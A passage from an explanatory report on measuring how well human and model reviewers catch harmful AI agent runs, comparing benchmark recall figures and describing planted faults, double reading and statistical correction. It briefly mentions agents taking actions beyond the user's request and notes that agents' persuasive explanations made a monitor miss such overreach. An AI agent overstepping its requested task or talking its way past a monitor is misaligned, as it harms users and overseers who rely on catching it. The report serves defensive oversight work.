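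In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied a problem closer to Tarnbrook's. They generated 1,000 agent traces, 497 of them unsafe, and tested 17 models on complete runs. The table compares two of these models with the reviewers described above and gives the precision each would have at Tarnbrook if one run in 1,000 were harmful.

| Reviewer | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at Tarnbrook |
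|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 on *ATBench* | 87.1% | 39.6% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash on *ATBench* | 71.0% | 18.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 checking every action, in Zhang and colleagues' test | 81.5% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| The same model with the tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| Anthropic's two-stage check | 83% | 0.4% per call | About 4%, for runs of five calls |

The rows can't be used to rank the models, because each test used different traces. Many of the safe traces in *ATBench* are versions of unsafe ones in which the agent resisted or correctly handled the danger, so they are easier to flag by mistake than a ticket note. The models tested in *ATBench* are also older than Claude Sonnet 5.5. Models built for safety checks weren't reliably better, and one, LlamaGuard3-8B, recognised only 3.8% of the unsafe traces.

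The models were much worse at explaining what had gone wrong. GPT-5.4 identified the source of the risk in 33.6% of the unsafe traces and the type of failure in 13.5%. The correct answers weren't always obvious, since human auditors had to change the detailed labels of 129 unsafe traces before Li and colleagues released the benchmark. Tarnbrook can use a model to decide which runs a person should read, but should be much more cautious about accepting its diagnosis.

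The model's judgement also depends on what it reads. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the tools' results. Adding these made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request, possibly because the agent's explanations were persuasive. Yet Cong and colleagues found that models needed approvals and other records to recognise most violations that depend on the state of the system. These findings are compatible if the reviewer gets those records from the company's own systems instead of from the agent.

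### Checking reviewers in use

Benchmarks can help Tarnbrook choose a reviewer, but it has to measure recall on its own runs. Four methods are available:

| Method | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading | How consistently reviewers judge the same runs | Whether both miss the same faults |
| Planted faults | Recall for the kinds of fault that someone planted | Recall for faults that nobody anticipated |
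| Random checks of unflagged runs | Whether automatic flags miss faults in large numbers | Whether recall is high when faults are very rare |
| A sample labelled by people | How far a model's fault rate differs from people's | Whether the people are right |

Having two people independently read the same traces helps estimate how many faults each one misses. Suppose they report 20 and 18 confirmed faults, 12 of them the same. The second person found 12 of the first person's 20, which suggests a recall of 60%, and the first found 12 of the second's 18, or 67%. Dividing 20 × 18 by 12 gives an estimate of 30 faults in total. The two found 26 between them, so they probably missed about four. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The method assumes that one person's misses don't depend on the other's. If some faults are hard for everyone to find, the true total is higher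 than the estimate and both recall figures are too high. Two sessions of the same model could appear almost perfect because they may miss the same faults.

**Planted faults.** Tarnbrook can copy old traces with known faults, change the names and dates, and mix them with the traces reviewers read that week. If reviewers recognise 40 of 50, their recall for these faults is 80%, with a 95% interval from 66% to 90%. The late toaster refund would make a good test because it looks like a normal run. Each faulty trace should have a matching trace without the fault, so that the test also measures false alarms. Reviewers shouldn't know which traces are planted, and Tarnbrook must leave all planted traces out of its fault rate. Reviewers who know that tests occur may still read more carefully than usual.

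**Random checks of unflagged runs.** If the tuned gate flags 44 of the 60 harmful runs, the other 16 are among about 56,400 unflagged ones. Suppose reviewers use five weeks of readings to check 3,000 unflagged runs and find no harm. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of unflagged runs could still be harmful, or 56 a week. Even if the reviewers never make mistakes, Tarnbrook could conclude only that the gate's recall is at least 44/(44 + 56), or 44%. Random checks are much more informative for ordinary faults in stratum C, where about one run in 100 is faulty.

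**A sample labelled by people.** Epidemiologists correct disease rates for the errors of an imperfect test, and Tarnbrook can do the same with a model reviewer. People label a random sample of runs, which provides estimates of the model's recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*. If the model flags a share *q* of all runs, the corrected fault rate is

(*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

This works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. In the earlier example, the tuned gate flags 5.97% of runs. With *r* = 72.8% and *f* = 5.9%, the formula gives the correct answer of about 60 harmful runs. If people had estimated *f* at 5.0%, the formula would give about 860, and at 6.0% it would give a negative number. Tarnbrook would need an extremely precise estimate of *f* and would have to measure it again whenever its provider updated the model.

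The correction also treats the human labels as correct. Tarnbrook's earlier estimate of 700 faulty runs a week counted only the faults that its reviewers recognised. If their recall is 80%, the corrected figure is 875. The planted faults gave an interval of 66% to 90% for recall, which would put the corrected figure between about 780 and 1,060, before allowing for sampling error.
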